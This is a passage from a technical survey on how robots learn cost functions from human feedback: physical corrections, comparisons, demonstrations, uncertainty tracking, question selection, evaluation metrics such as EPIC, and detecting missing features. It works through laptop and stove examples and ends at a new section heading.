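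Mehta and colleagues compared StROL with the ordinary update, one-at-a-time learning and the method in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), which discounts pushes that the robot's features cannot explain. In one simulation, a robot car inferred whether the driver behind it would change lanes. In another, simulated people corrected an arm near a cup and a plate. StROL did best when people's behavior matched the training model. When people were noisier and more biased, StROL still did best in the arm simulation, but it had no clear lead in the driving simulation. When the true weights came from an unexpected prior, it did about as well as the existing methods.

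They then asked 12 people to teach a real arm three tasks. People spent less time correcting the arm when it used StROL than when it used one-at-a-time learning or the method that discounts unexplained pushes, and StROL's regret was lower (p < 0.05 for both). Participants also found StROL more intuitive to teach. The prior included the right behaviour for only two of the three tasks, and the main tests averaged over all three, so they don't show how much StROL helped on the task the prior left out. The study also didn't compare StROL with the ordinary all-at-once update. StROL could benefit a designer who has good evidence about what people usually want, but Mehta and colleagues recommend a smaller correction to the learning rule when the prior or the model of the person is unreliable.

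## Keeping uncertainty, combining feedback and choosing questions

Most of the update rules described so far give the robot a single set of weights. After a few corrections, many other sets fit the feedback equally well, and some of them lead to different plans.

### Cuts through the space of weights

In the laptop scene, each pair of weights is a point on a plane, with the weight on length along one axis and the weight on exposure along the other. "B is better than A" means that −0.2w₁ + 0.5w₂ ≥ 0. The boundary is a straight line through the origin, and the answer rules out every point on one side. "C is better than B" means that −0.4w₁ + 0.3w₂ ≥ 0, which has a steeper boundary. With more features, the space has more dimensions, but each boundary is still flat.

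We fix the weight on length at 1 and assume that r, the weight on exposure, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 4 before the person states any preference. If the person prefers B to A, r must be between 0.4 and 4, and if they also prefer C to B, it must be between 1.33 and 4.

Every value in that last range selects C. In the other room from the introduction, though, going around the laptop (length 1.85, no exposure) has a lower cost than passing over it (length 1.0, exposure 0.5) only if r is above 1.7. The single estimate r = 1.5 therefore wrongly favours passing over the laptop, although 86% of the remaining range favours going around.

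Keeping the whole range does not always change the plan. Because the cost is a weighted sum, a path's average cost over all the remaining weights equals its cost under the average weights. A robot that only minimizes average cost can therefore plan with the average, here r = 2.67. The spread matters when the robot can ask another question, or when the designer wants to avoid a bad outcome even if it is unlikely.

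### Softening the cuts

If the robot permanently discards all weights that conflict with an answer, one mistaken answer can rule out the true weights. With a Bayesian posterior, the robot instead lowers the probability of weights that fit an answer badly, without ruling them out. It calculates the posterior with Bayes' rule, using the logistic formula for the probability of each answer.

| Feedback | Chance that A is best | B | C |
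|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 23% | 67% |
| Both answers, if people never err | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Both answers, β = 5 | 1% | 10% | 89% |
| Both answers, β = 1 | 5% | 16% | 79% |

With β = 1, the robot learns very little from two correct answers, because under the model someone this careless would give similar answers regardless of their preferences.

With two or three features, the robot can calculate the posterior on a grid. Jeon and colleagues used 1,371 candidate weight vectors in a robot-arm demonstration with three features. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of features, so larger problems need a more compact representation of the robot's uncertainty.

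### Corrections that give only a direction

A person may see that a robot arm should move left without knowing how far. *Learning from Human Directional Corrections* (Jin, Murphey and colleagues, 2020) uses the direction of a push and ignores its size. The method assumes only that a small change to the motor inputs in that direction would lower the true cost. Half of all possible directions meet this condition.

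Coactive learning requires the corrected path itself to be better than the robot's original path, which becomes harder as the robot improves. In the one-dimensional example from the previous section, the robot shifts its path s centimetres away from a laptop, and the person's best shift is 3 cm. If the robot is at 2.5 cm, a push away from the laptop improves the path only if it adds less than 1 cm, because a larger push would overshoot 3 cm by more than the original 0.5 cm error.

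The method keeps a region of possible weights and repeats three steps.

1. Take the weights at the centre of the region and plan a path with them.
2. When the person pushes, calculate how each feature would change if the motor inputs moved slightly in that direction. The true weights must make the total change in cost negative, which gives a linear inequality.
3. Remove all the weights that break the inequality.

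The cut always passes through the robot's current weights. The planned path is optimal under those weights, so a very small change to the inputs does not alter its cost. A cut through the centre removes a large part of the region, as in Gollapudi and colleagues' centre-of-gravity algorithm.

In the one-dimensional example, suppose the weight lies between 0 and 10. The robot tries 5, and the person pushes it back towards the laptop, which leaves 0 to 5. It tries 2.5, and the person pushes it away, which leaves 2.5 to 5. Two more pushes leave 2.5 to 3.1. With more features, the robot uses convex optimization to find the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the remaining region, and tries the weights at its centre.

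With d features, Jin and colleagues give an upper limit of 1 − 1/d on the share of the volume that survives each cut. If no weight can be larger than R, the volume falls to (2ε)ᵈ after at most

K = d ln(R/ε) / −ln(1 − 1/d)

corrections. For a simulated pendulum with four features, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, K is 55.

The stated limit is slightly too strong for two features. If the region is a triangle, the ellipse's centre is the triangle's centroid, and a cut through it parallel to one side can leave 5/9 of the area, more than the stated 1/2. This example causes no problem for the tests, which used four to seven features. A small volume does not guarantee that every weight is accurate, because the region could be long and thin.

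A more practical weakness is that each cut is permanent. If someone bumps the arm towards the laptop when the robot is at 2.5, the region becomes 0 to 2.5, and later cuts can't bring back the true weight of 3. Jin and colleagues therefore let the robot average several pushes before each cut, and require only the average to point the right way. If each push is right 80% of the time, four single-push cuts are all right 41% of the time. Taking the majority of three pushes for each cut raises this to 64%, but requires three times as many pushes.

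Seventeen volunteers from an engineering college played two computer games to compare the method with the ordinary feature-difference update. They used a keyboard to teach a simulated arm to avoid an obstacle and a simulated quadrotor to fly through a gate, playing five rounds of each game with each method.

| Game | What the robot used | Successful rounds | Corrections per successful round |
|---|---|---|---|
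| Arm | Direction only | 98% | 3.7 |
| Arm | Direction and size | 80% | 11.2 |
| Quadrotor | Direction only | 94% | 3.3 |
| Quadrotor | Direction and size | 82% | 12.2 |

People needed far fewer corrections than K because the robot's motion became acceptable well before its weights were accurate. The difference between the methods is large, but the interface probably increased it, because the game measured the size of a correction by how long the person held down a key, which is a much less natural way to show distance than moving an arm by hand. Another person taught a real quadrotor to fly through a gate with three corrections.

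### Tracking how sure the robot is of each weight

*Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (Losey and O'Malley, 2018) describes the robot's uncertainty about the person's weights with a Gaussian distribution instead of a region. It tracks the weights with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. The measurements here are the features of the corrected paths.

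The update has the same form as the perceptron, but a matrix K replaces the step size:

w ← w + KD

K = (P + M)Hᵀ[H(P + M)Hᵀ + N]⁻¹

P ← (I − KH)(P + M)

D is the feature difference, as before. P is the covariance matrix, which gives the uncertainty in each weight and how errors in different weights are correlated. N is the noise in people's corrections, and M allows for preferences that drift over time. H measures how much the features of the planned path fall as the weights rise.

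In the one-dimensional example, H is 1. If the robot's estimate starts at 0 with P = 1, N = 1 and M = 0, then K is ½, and a correction to a shift of 3 moves the estimate to 1.5. P falls to ½, so K is ⅓ for the next correction, and a second correction to 3 moves the estimate to 2. The update from the previous section gave the same values once we restored its missing slope factor. The filter takes smaller steps as its uncertainty falls, so it does not overshoot.

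The filter treats each correction as a noisy demonstration, which assumes that the person aims for the best path and misses it at random. If the person always gets tired and stops at 2, the estimate after nine corrections is 1.8 with a standard deviation of 0.32, so the true weight of 3 is almost four standard deviations away. The variance shrinks around the wrong value because it accounts for random error but not for a consistent habit of stopping early.

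Losey and O'Malley tested this kind of problem with simulated people who corrected only the worst waypoint of each path. The robot had to learn whether to carry coffee over a laptop and across a table, in 48 possible scenes. The filter learned faster and had lower regret than a perceptron whose step size matched the filter's average. Losey and O'Malley did not use these simulations to check whether the true weights fell within the filter's estimated uncertainty as often as they should, and no real people took part.

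They also used the uncertainty to plan more cautiously. The robot considers its best estimate and, for each feature, two alternatives one standard deviation away, then chooses the path with the lowest worst-case cost. Suppose its estimate of r is 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. In the other room, the path over the laptop costs 1.75 under the best estimate and 2.0 in the worst case, while the way around always costs 1.85. The robot therefore goes around, although it would go over the laptop if it used only its best estimate.

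### One model for every kind of feedback

A person may at different times demonstrate a task, push the robot's arm, or switch the robot off. To combine this feedback, the robot needs the probability of each kind under the same weights. The noisily rational formula gives these probabilities once the designer has specified, for each kind of feedback, the options a person can choose from and the path each option stands for, as Jeon and colleagues do.

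| Feedback | Options | Path that an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two paths shown | The path itself |
| Demonstration | Every possible path | The path itself |
| Correction | Every push possible at that moment | The planned path, bent by the push |
| Improvement | The robot's path and the person's | The path itself |
| Switching off | Press the button or do nothing | Stop and stay there, or finish the plan |
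| Instruction | Every instruction the person could give | Any path that fits the words, with equal chances |
| Praise or criticism | Praise or criticise | The robot's path, or the one the person expected |
| Hand-written reward | Every reward the designer could have written | What the robot does with it in the training scenes |

If the pieces of feedback are independent given the weights, the robot can multiply their probabilities. Each kind of feedback can have its own β, because a person may be careful when comparing paths on a screen but clumsy when pushing the robot's arm.

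The features also affect what the robot can learn from the switch. Suppose the robot is carrying the cup along A, and the person stops it after 0.4 of the length, before it reaches the laptop. Stopping is shorter than finishing A and exposes the laptop less, so every pair of positive weights favours stopping, and the robot learns almost nothing about r from the press. If we add a cost of 1.5 for an undelivered cup, stopping costs 1.9 and finishing A costs 1 + 0.8r. Pressing the switch then suggests that r is at least 1.125.

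Jeon and colleagues combined a hand-written reward, an improvement and a comparison to teach a robot arm to balance efficiency against its distance from a person and a table. The hand-written reward worked in two training scenes, but many of the weights consistent with it gave bad paths in two test scenes. After the improvement and the comparison were added, every remaining set of weights gave a path with the same features as the best one in all four scenes. The feedback was always consistent with the true weights, so the example shows how the constraints combine but not how well the method copes with mistakes.

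### Wrong options and wrong β

As in the introduction, what the robot learns from a push from A to B depends on which options it assumes the person had, even when it allows for mistakes. With β = 5, if the robot assumes the only options were A and B, C has a 76% posterior probability of being the best path. If it assumes C was also an option, the probability is 45% for B and 41% for C.

A wrong β is most harmful when the robot combines several kinds of feedback, because the β values set how much each kind counts. Suppose a person says on a screen that C is better than B, but later bumps the arm from C to B, which the robot treats as choosing B over C. The two pieces of feedback conflict, and their β values determine which one counts more.

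| β for the screen answer | β for the push | Chance that the person prefers C to B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 81% |
| 5 | 5 | 56% |
| 1 | 5 | 37% |

The designer's assumption about who is careful, and when, decides which path the robot considers more likely to be right.

Jeon and colleagues relate β to a person's average loss, which is how much worse their choices are, on average, than the best option. If we know only this loss, the distribution over choices that assumes nothing further is the noisily rational one, and each average loss corresponds to one β. For someone with weights (1, 2) choosing among A, B and C, β = 1 gives an average loss of 0.24, and β = 5 gives 0.06. A designer may find it easier to estimate a loss than to guess β directly. The robot can also estimate β separately for each push. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations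 and Physical Corrections* does this to detect pushes that the robot's features cannot explain.

### Combining feedback without a list of features

In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) replace the weighted sum of features with neural networks, so a person can teach a task without predefined features. They convert demonstrations, corrections and preferences into comparisons and train the networks on them with the logistic loss.

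For a demonstration, the program generates random smooth variations of the person's path and trains the network to score the original higher. For a correction, it trains the network to score the corrected segment higher than both the robot's own segment and random variations of the correction. For a ranking of paths, it trains the network only on the order the person gave.

Comparing a correction with its own variations assumes that the person's path was the best among similar ones for that part of the task. If someone gives up at B and C is among the variations, the network learns that B is better than C. Smaller variations reduce this risk, but the network learns less from them about paths that differ more from the correction.

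Mehta and Losey tested the method on a simulated seven-jointed arm that had to carry coffee near a table or around a laptop. Fifteen simulated people gave each learner six pieces of feedback per task. The learner that received two pieces of each kind had significantly lower regret than learners that received six of one kind or three each of two kinds (p < 0.05). It also did better than three other methods without features, including one that learned from two demonstrations and four preferences.

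The combined learner's regret was similar to that of a learner that used Jeon and colleagues' model with all the relevant features supplied. This is encouraging, but failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than showing that the two are equal. Six pieces of feedback can also take different amounts of work, since a demonstration takes much longer than a choice between two paths. In a separate study with real people, participants preferred the combined learner to the imitation-learning methods tested.

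### Choosing the next question

If the robot can choose which two paths to show, it should pick a pair whose answer is likely to tell it something new. The usual measure is expected information gain:

information = H(answer) − average of H(answer | w)

H is entropy, which measures the uncertainty of the answer in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0. The left-hand term is the robot's uncertainty about the person's answer. The right-hand term is how uncertain the answer would still be if the robot knew the weights, averaged over the posterior. The difference is the uncertainty that comes from not knowing the weights.

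Suppose again that r is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 4. If one path is 0.4 longer than another but has 0.2 less exposure, the person should choose the longer path when r is above 2. If people never make mistakes, the answer halves the range and gives 1 bit of information, the most a choice between two options can give. The comparison between A and B splits the range at 0.4, so the robot can already guess the answer and learns only 0.47 bits from it on average.

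Mistakes change the order.

| Question | Splits r at | No mistakes | β = 5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.4 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| B or C | 1.33 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 more length, 0.2 less exposure | 2 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 0.8 more length, 0.4 less exposure | 2 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.04 |

With β = 5, the question that splits the range in half gives less information than the comparison between A and B. The two paths in the halving question differ in cost by at most 0.4 for any r in the range, so the person often answers almost at random. Doubling both differences keeps the same split but more than doubles the information, because the person can more easily tell which path they prefer. With β = 1, the comparison between A and B becomes the most informative of the four questions.

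A robot that only tries to remove as much of the range as possible would miss this, because it would rate the two even splits as equally good. Information gain penalizes hard questions, but only when the difficulty comes from similar costs. It does not account for paths that are long, hard to see or different in many ways at once, unless the designer lowers β for them. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) also considers the person's ability to answer when choosing questions, to try to make the questions easier.

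A neural network has no simple range of weights to split, so Mehta and Losey train three networks on the same feedback and use their disagreement to measure uncertainty. If two networks give one path a 100% chance of being better and the third gives the other path 100%, asking which path is better is expected to provide 0.92 bits of information. If all three give each path a 50% chance, asking is expected to provide none. The networks can also agree and all be wrong, in which case the robot will not ask.

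A robot that learns from corrections can choose the scene instead of the pair of paths. Losey and O'Malley's robot picks the scene that should leave it with the least uncertainty. It can calculate the remaining uncertainty in advance because the update to P does not use the correction. In their simulations, the robot avoided scenes where the laptop was too far away for small corrections to change its exposure. Choosing scenes helped most when the robot already had a good estimate of one weight and a poor estimate of the other.

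### Choosing the kind of feedback

The same measure can show whether a demonstration or a comparison would be more informative. If the person never makes mistakes, a demonstration in the laptop scene has three possible outcomes and gives 1.21 bits of information, more than any choice between two paths. But if the person demonstrates C, r must be between 1.33 and 4, and they would demonstrate C again for any value in that range. A second demonstration in the same scene would therefore add no information, while a comparison that splits the new range at 2.67 would add one bit.

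Jeon and colleagues found this pattern in simulations on grids of 25 by 25 cells with three features. For each of ten successive questions, their program chose whether to ask for a demonstration or a comparison. They averaged the results over 50 sets of true weights. Demonstrations were best early on and comparisons later. Using both gave lower regret than demonstrations alone, and reached that level in fewer questions than comparisons alone.

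The program scored a demonstration by how much of the weight space would remain on average, but a comparison by how much would remain in the worst case, which favors demonstrations. The simulated people also answered perfectly, and every question counted as one step no matter how long it would take a real person to answer.

Other work fixes the order of feedback in advance. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan and colleagues (2019) use demonstrations to roughly estimate the reward, then ask for comparisons. In numerical experiments, this was significantly more efficient than asking for comparisons from the start. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* uses the same order, and Mehta and Losey cite a proof that collecting demonstrations before asking questions is best. This order makes sense because the robot can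 adapt its questions to what the demonstrations showed, whereas a person gives much the same demonstration whatever the robot already knows.

The order assumes that the person will give demonstrations. Jeon and colleagues point out that a designer can also account for the person's time. If a demonstration takes a minute and a comparison takes four seconds, the demonstration in the laptop scene gives 0.02 bits per second, and a comparison that splits the range evenly gives 0.25. On that measure, the robot should start with comparisons, especially if the person would struggle to steer the arm.

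When a person can choose what kind of feedback to give, that choice, which Jeon and colleagues call meta-choice, may be informative. Someone who switches the robot off instead of pushing it may think that no small correction would have been enough. But they may just have been standing next to the switch, so the robot needs to know which kinds of feedback were available before it draws that conclusion.

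## Testing the learned cost and finding missing features

The robot's learned weights fit the feedback it received, but the designer still has to find out whether they work in other rooms. Researchers mostly use four tests. They calculate regret in new scenes, count the corrections a person makes before stopping, measure the angle between the learned and true weights, or check how well the learned cost predicts corrections held out from training.

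### What each test can miss

The table shows scores for three sets of learned weights. The person's true weights are (1, 2). The other room is the one from the introduction, where the robot can pass over a laptop or go around it.

| Learned weights | Laptop scene | Laptop scene, if a chair blocks C | Other room | Angle to the true weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1.5) | C, regret 0 | B, regret 0 | Over the laptop, regret 0.15 | 7° |
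| (1, 4) | C, regret 0 | B, regret 0 | Around, regret 0 | 13° |
| (−1, −0.5) | C, regret 0 | A, regret 0.8 | Around, regret 0 | 143° |

All three sets do well in the original scene. The last set rewards the robot for long paths and for exposing the laptop, and it selects C only because C is the longest path. It passes in the other room for the same reason and fails when a chair blocks C. Regret in new scenes is the closest of the four measures to what the person cares about, but it depends on which scenes the tester thought of. Regret also combines errors in the weights with errors in the planner, so a bad path may come from a poor search even when the weights are good.

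The angle does not depend on the choice of scenes, but it can rank sets of weights wrongly. The first set is at a smaller angle to the true weights than the second, yet only the first fails in the other room. The angle also changes with the units. If we measure exposure in units a tenth of the size, the exposure weights shrink to a tenth, and the first two angles become 3° and 10°.

Counting corrections doesn't require knowing the true weights, so a designer can do it in someone's home. But people may stop correcting because they are tired or because the path is good enough. Someone who tolerates 0.5 of extra cost would never correct the first robot in the other room.

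Predicting held-out corrections doesn't require the true weights either. A held-out correction from A to B would show that the last set of weights is wrong, because it ranks A above B. However, predicting people's habits improves a model's score on this test, just as predicting their preferences does. If everyone gives up correcting the path at B, a cost function that makes B the best path will predict their corrections very well.

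Testing only on a random split of the data can also hide a model's problems with new people. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* tested six models on both a random split of the corrections and a split in which nobody appeared in both the training and test data. Most of the models did about as well either way. But on unseen people, the adapted version of MILE was significantly worse at inferring goals, and the model trained on matched points was significantly worse at forecasting interventions.

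### Costs that agree in training and disagree elsewhere

Collecting more feedback doesn't always narrow down the weights. If a person who never errs demonstrates C a thousand times in the laptop scene, every ratio above 4/3 still fits the demonstrations. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what stays undetermined even with unlimited data. They call a reward function partially identifiable if other reward functions would produce the same data. This ambiguity is harmless when all of those functions lead to the same behaviour.

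| Unlimited feedback of this kind | What it leaves undetermined |
|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrations | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in the states the demonstrations visit |
| Noisily rational comparisons of path fragments, with β known | Only the cost of steps that are impossible in the training environment |
| Error-free comparisons of path fragments | Also the scale of the costs and, in some environments, more than the scale |

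Noisy comparisons provide more information than error-free ones when the error rate indicates how far apart two costs are, as it does under the logistic rule. This works only if the person errs exactly as the rule predicts.

If the robot stays in one environment, most kinds of feedback are enough to find the best behaviour there. Error-free comparisons are an exception when outcomes are random, because the order of the outcomes doesn't show whether a gamble is worth taking.

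A learned cost that fits the demonstrations can be wrong in a new environment. Suppose a robot puts a cup on a shelf, where it tips over half the time. A cost of 1 for tipping and 0 for standing has the same average as the reverse, so demonstrations cannot distinguish the two. On a wet shelf, where the cup tips nine times in ten, the two costs average 0.9 and 0.1. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the feedback depends only on such averages, the learned reward's average in the new environment can take any value for every action whose outcome probabilities differ between the two environments. In the cup example, comparing a standing cup with a tipped one would distinguish the two costs, because the person judges the outcome itself.

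The proof allows a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state. A weighted sum of a few features is much more restricted, but a feature that never varies in training can still have any weight. If no training kitchen contains a stove, the robot can't learn from the feedback how close it may go to one. Combining two kinds of feedback helps only if they leave different aspects of the reward undetermined, and Skalse and colleagues found that most kinds leave similar aspects undetermined in a fixed environment. They suggest collecting data from several environments.

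### Comparing the cost functions themselves

When researchers know the true cost function, they can compare it with the learned one directly. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposes a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which requires no planning and ignores differences that never change the best behaviour.

One such difference is scale. Another is shaping, which adds γh(s′) − h(s) to the reward for each step from state s to state s′. Here h is any function of the state, and γ is a discount rate that makes later rewards count less. With γ = 1, the added terms cancel along a path and leave h(goal) − h(start), which is the same for every path between those two points. EPIC removes the shaping by averaging over states and actions, then calculates the correlation ρ between the two functions over a broad set of steps:

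distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for perfect agreement and 1 for perfect disagreement. We can apply the second stage to the total costs of the three paths in the laptop scene. The robot's starting weights, (1, 0), are 0.97 from the person's. The weights (−1, −0.5) are 0.5 away, so the distance shows a fault that we couldn't see from the robot's choice of C. But (1, 1.5) and (1, 4) are both 0.06 away, although only (1, 1.5) fails in the other room.

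A small distance therefore limits regret without ruling it out. Gleave and colleagues prove that

regret ≤ 16K‖R‖ × distance / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward function and K measures how well the steps used in the comparison cover the steps the robot will take. K is at least 1. With γ = 0.99, the distance is multiplied by at least 1,600 times ‖R‖, so the bound is useful only for very small distances.

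*STARC* (2023) shows that EPIC cannot bound regret as a share of the reward at stake, and that a large EPIC distance does not guarantee high worst-case regret. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that removing the shaping also means evaluating the learned function outside its training data, where its values may be inaccurate. Gleave and colleagues include impossible steps on purpose, since they may become possible in another environment. Both positions seem reasonable, because the values a neural network gives to unfamiliar steps are unreliable but will still affect the robot's behavior if it encounters those steps.

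Outside experiments, nobody has the true function to compare a learned one with. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing functions learned by different methods or from different data, because a large group that agrees is more likely to be right. This wouldn't reveal a feature that every function lacks. If none of the robots can measure the distance to a stove, for example, their learned functions can agree and still be wrong.

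### Two kinds of test that are too easy

Researchers often test learners on simulated people because this lets the researchers set the true weights. The test is too easy when the simulated person chooses by the same formula that the learner assumes. For example, a logistic learner will recover the weights of a noisily rational simulated person if it gets enough varied answers. This tests the code and shows how much data the learner needs, but it can't show whether real people follow the formula.

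Suppose a real person treats costs within 0.3 of each other as equal and breaks the tie by taking the shorter path. With true weights of (1, 2), they would choose B over A and B over C every time. The logistic learner would estimate that r is between 0.4 and 4/3, and more answers would only increase its confidence in that range. A fairer simulation includes people whose choices violate the learner's assumptions, as some tests of StROL did.

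In studies with real people, researchers often tell the participants what to want. For *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, each participant first watched the robot's faulty path and then the path they should teach it. This gave the researchers a known answer to score against, but people at home have no such path to copy. They may be unsure what they want, settle for less than the best, or change their minds halfway through.

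In a complementary test, people would teach the robot their own preferences, then choose between its path and others in a new room without knowing which path is the robot's. This would show whether they like the result, but it would not give a regret figure.

### A correction that no weights can explain

Suppose the robot has learned the weights (0.4, 0.8) and moves to a second kitchen. The three paths have the same lengths and exposures as before, but C now passes a hot stove. The robot takes C, and the person moves it back to B.

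The robot measures only length and exposure, so it learns that r is at most 4/3, but the corrections in the first kitchen implied that r is at least 4/3. The coactive update changes the weights to (0.8, 0.5), and the robot then takes B in both kitchens. If the person corrects it in the first kitchen, the weights return to (0.4, 0.8), and the robot takes C in both. The weights can alternate like this indefinitely. Every correction works in the kitchen where the person gives it, so a test in that kitchen does not reveal the problem.

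Misspecification means that no setting of the weights on the known features matches what the person wants. Keeping a probability distribution over the weights doesn't solve this, because the distribution shows only which settings are more probable than others, and all of them could be wrong.

"Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification" detects the problem by estimating β along with the weights. A high β fits well if some weights explain the feedback. If none do, the person's choices look random under any weights, and only a low β fits. The method fixes the weight vector's length at 1 because larger weights could otherwise make up for a lower β.

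In our example, if the weights give probability p to choosing C over B in the first kitchen, they give probability 1 − p to choosing B over C in the second. The probability of both choices is p(1 − p), which is at most ¼, so no weights can fit the two corrections better than choosing between B and C at random each time.

The researchers tried this with 12 people who guided a seven-jointed arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot considered 19 weight vectors over three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop.

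| What people demonstrated | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|
| Avoiding the laptop | The right weights with high β, for 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Staying away from their own body, which the robot did not measure | No clear weights, with β near its lowest value |
| The same, from another starting position | For some demonstrations, avoiding the laptop with high β |
| Staying close to the table | Unclear from one demonstration, but right from all 12 together |

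The third row is a false negative. Some paths that kept the cup away from the person also kept it away from the laptop, so a known feature explained them well. The last row shows nearly the opposite problem. The best path by the robot's measure lowers the cup to the table at once and keeps it there, but most people lowered it gradually. Their demonstrations therefore looked noisy even though the robot knew the right feature.

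### Learning less from unexplained pushes

That calculation is too slow to repeat during a push. For corrections, the researchers instead measured how much of the person's effort the known features could account for. Let u be the push and u* the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. The estimate is

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the weight on effort. Suppose k is 2, λ is 1, and the robot measures only the cup's height. If someone pushes 1 unit down and 0.3 units sideways, β̂ is 1/0.09, or about 11. If they push 1 unit down and 3 units sideways, it is 1/9, or about 0.11, because most of the effort had no effect on height.

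The robot then scales down its ordinary update:

w ← w + αgD

The factor g is between 0 and 1, and it is lower when β̂ suggests that the known features don't explain the push. At g = 1 the robot makes the usual update, and at g = 0 it ignores the correction.

The researchers recorded corrections from 12 other people while the robot was not learning, to relate β̂ to g. They knew which feature each person was trying to change, so they could run the analysis with and without it. β̂ was significantly higher when the robot had that feature (p = 0.0017). Pushes aimed at a missing feature still changed the known features noticeably, which is how an ordinary learner learns preferences that nobody expressed.

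Another 12 people then corrected a learning robot in four tasks, and the robot could measure the feature that needed correcting in only two of them. When the feature was missing, scaling the update gave a path with features closer to the target's (p = 0.001) and moved the weights around less (p = 0.0025). When the robot had the feature, neither measure differed significantly. People also reported less unintended learning (p = 0.0046), but they did not think the robot completed the task or understood them any better.

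That makes sense, because the method only limits the damage. A robot that cannot measure the cup's angle still can't learn to keep the cup upright. The calibration data also came from the same laboratory and from similar corrections, so the estimates may be less reliable elsewhere.

The stove example shows another weakness. Moving the arm from C straight to B shortens the path efficiently, and the robot can measure length, so the push could have a high β̂ and the robot would learn from it in full. Each correction makes sense alone, and only comparing the two kitchens reveals that a feature is missing. The researchers acknowledge that the wrong features can seem to explain a single input well, and that this happens more often as the robot's set of possible cost functions grows. A designer should therefore store corrections from different scenes and check them together, even if the robot also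 checks each push as it happens.

### Noise, a changed mind or a missing feature

Feedback that the learned cost explains poorly doesn't prove that a feature is missing. The person may have been careless, or may have changed their mind between the two kitchens. More corrections in both kitchens can help distinguish these explanations.

| Explanation | In the first kitchen from now on | In the second kitchen from now on |
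|---|---|---|
| Careless choices between B and C | Sometimes B, sometimes C | Sometimes B, sometimes C |
| A changed mind | B | B |
| A missing feature | C | B |

Suppose the person chooses C five times in the first kitchen and B five times in the second. If the known features were complete and the choices were independent, the probability of this pattern would be p⁵(1 − p)⁵, where p is the probability of choosing C. This is at most 1 in 1,024, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the pattern. A change of mind is also unlikely if the visits alternated between the kitchens, since the person would have had to change their mind every time.

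If all five visits to the first kitchen came before the five to the second, the robot could not tell whether the person had changed their mind or its cost function was missing a feature. The Kalman filter that Losey and O'Malley used, which allows preferences to drift, would treat the stove's effect as drift. "Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification" leaves changes of mind to future work. Its method also can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose, such as one that ignores the habit of stopping early.

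How a robot should respond to a low β depends on its job. The researchers suggest that a robot working jointly with someone could stop and ask for clarification, while one that receives only occasional corrections could ignore those it can't explain. Ignoring corrections near a hot stove seems unwise, because the person would have to keep pushing the robot.

### Teaching the missing feature

Coactive critiquing adds a feature when the person can state it. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) lets the person show the feature instead. When β̂ is too low, the robot asks for feature traces, which are short movements from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is absent. To teach closeness to the stove, the person would hold the robot's arm over the stove and move it away, then repeat this in other directions and from other heights.

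A neural network φ maps each state to a value between 0 and 1. It is trained to give every earlier state in a trace a higher value than every later one, using the Bradley-Terry formula with φ in place of the negative cost.

Additional pairs train the network to give all traces about the same starting value and about the same ending value. This produces a lot of data for little effort. A trace of 39 states, the average length in one experiment, gives 741 ordered pairs, so ten traces give 7,410, plus 90 pairs that match the starts and ends. But the pairs overlap heavily, so they carry much less information than the same number of separate answers.

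The robot then adds the feature with a weight of 0 and reuses the push that its earlier features could not explain. It updates only the weight of the feature that the push changed most. In the second kitchen, suppose closeness to the stove is 1 on C and 0 on A and B. The correction from C to B changes length by 0.4, exposure by 0.3 and closeness by 1. With a step size of 1, the weights become (0.4, 0.8, 1). The robot now chooses B in the second kitchen and C in the first, so one correction is enough to resolve the conflict.

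Bobu and colleagues tested the method on a seven-jointed arm with traces from an expert who knew the algorithm. In three tasks, the robot knew two features and had to learn a third. They compared the method with inverse reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learned the reward from demonstrations. Feature traces gave rewards closer to the true one with every amount of data tested (p < 0.0001), although the demonstrations contained more states. The resulting paths were also better on 100 random pairs of start and goal positions (p = 0.0001). One likely reason is that a good demonstration never goes over the laptop, so it contains no examples of the states the robot should avoid.

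Twelve people new to the method then taught three features in a simulator, using ten traces for each. Their features were much better than random ones and not significantly worse than the expert's (p = 0.096), though a real difference could easily go undetected with so few people. Rewards built on these features were still closer to the true reward than rewards learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm. The participants taught only the features, and an expert supplied the corrections that set the weights in both cases.

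The researchers also told participants which features to teach. In practice, someone who has just pulled a robot arm away from a stove has to recognize that closeness was the problem, then produce traces that vary it. That may be easy for a stove but hard for something like comfort. The network also did badly when it received both the positions and the orientation of the arm, because it learned accidental correlations between them. The reported results therefore use one or the other. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the approach to demonstrations. The person first teaches each feature with traces, then demonstrates how to combine them.

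### Moving the objects instead of the robot

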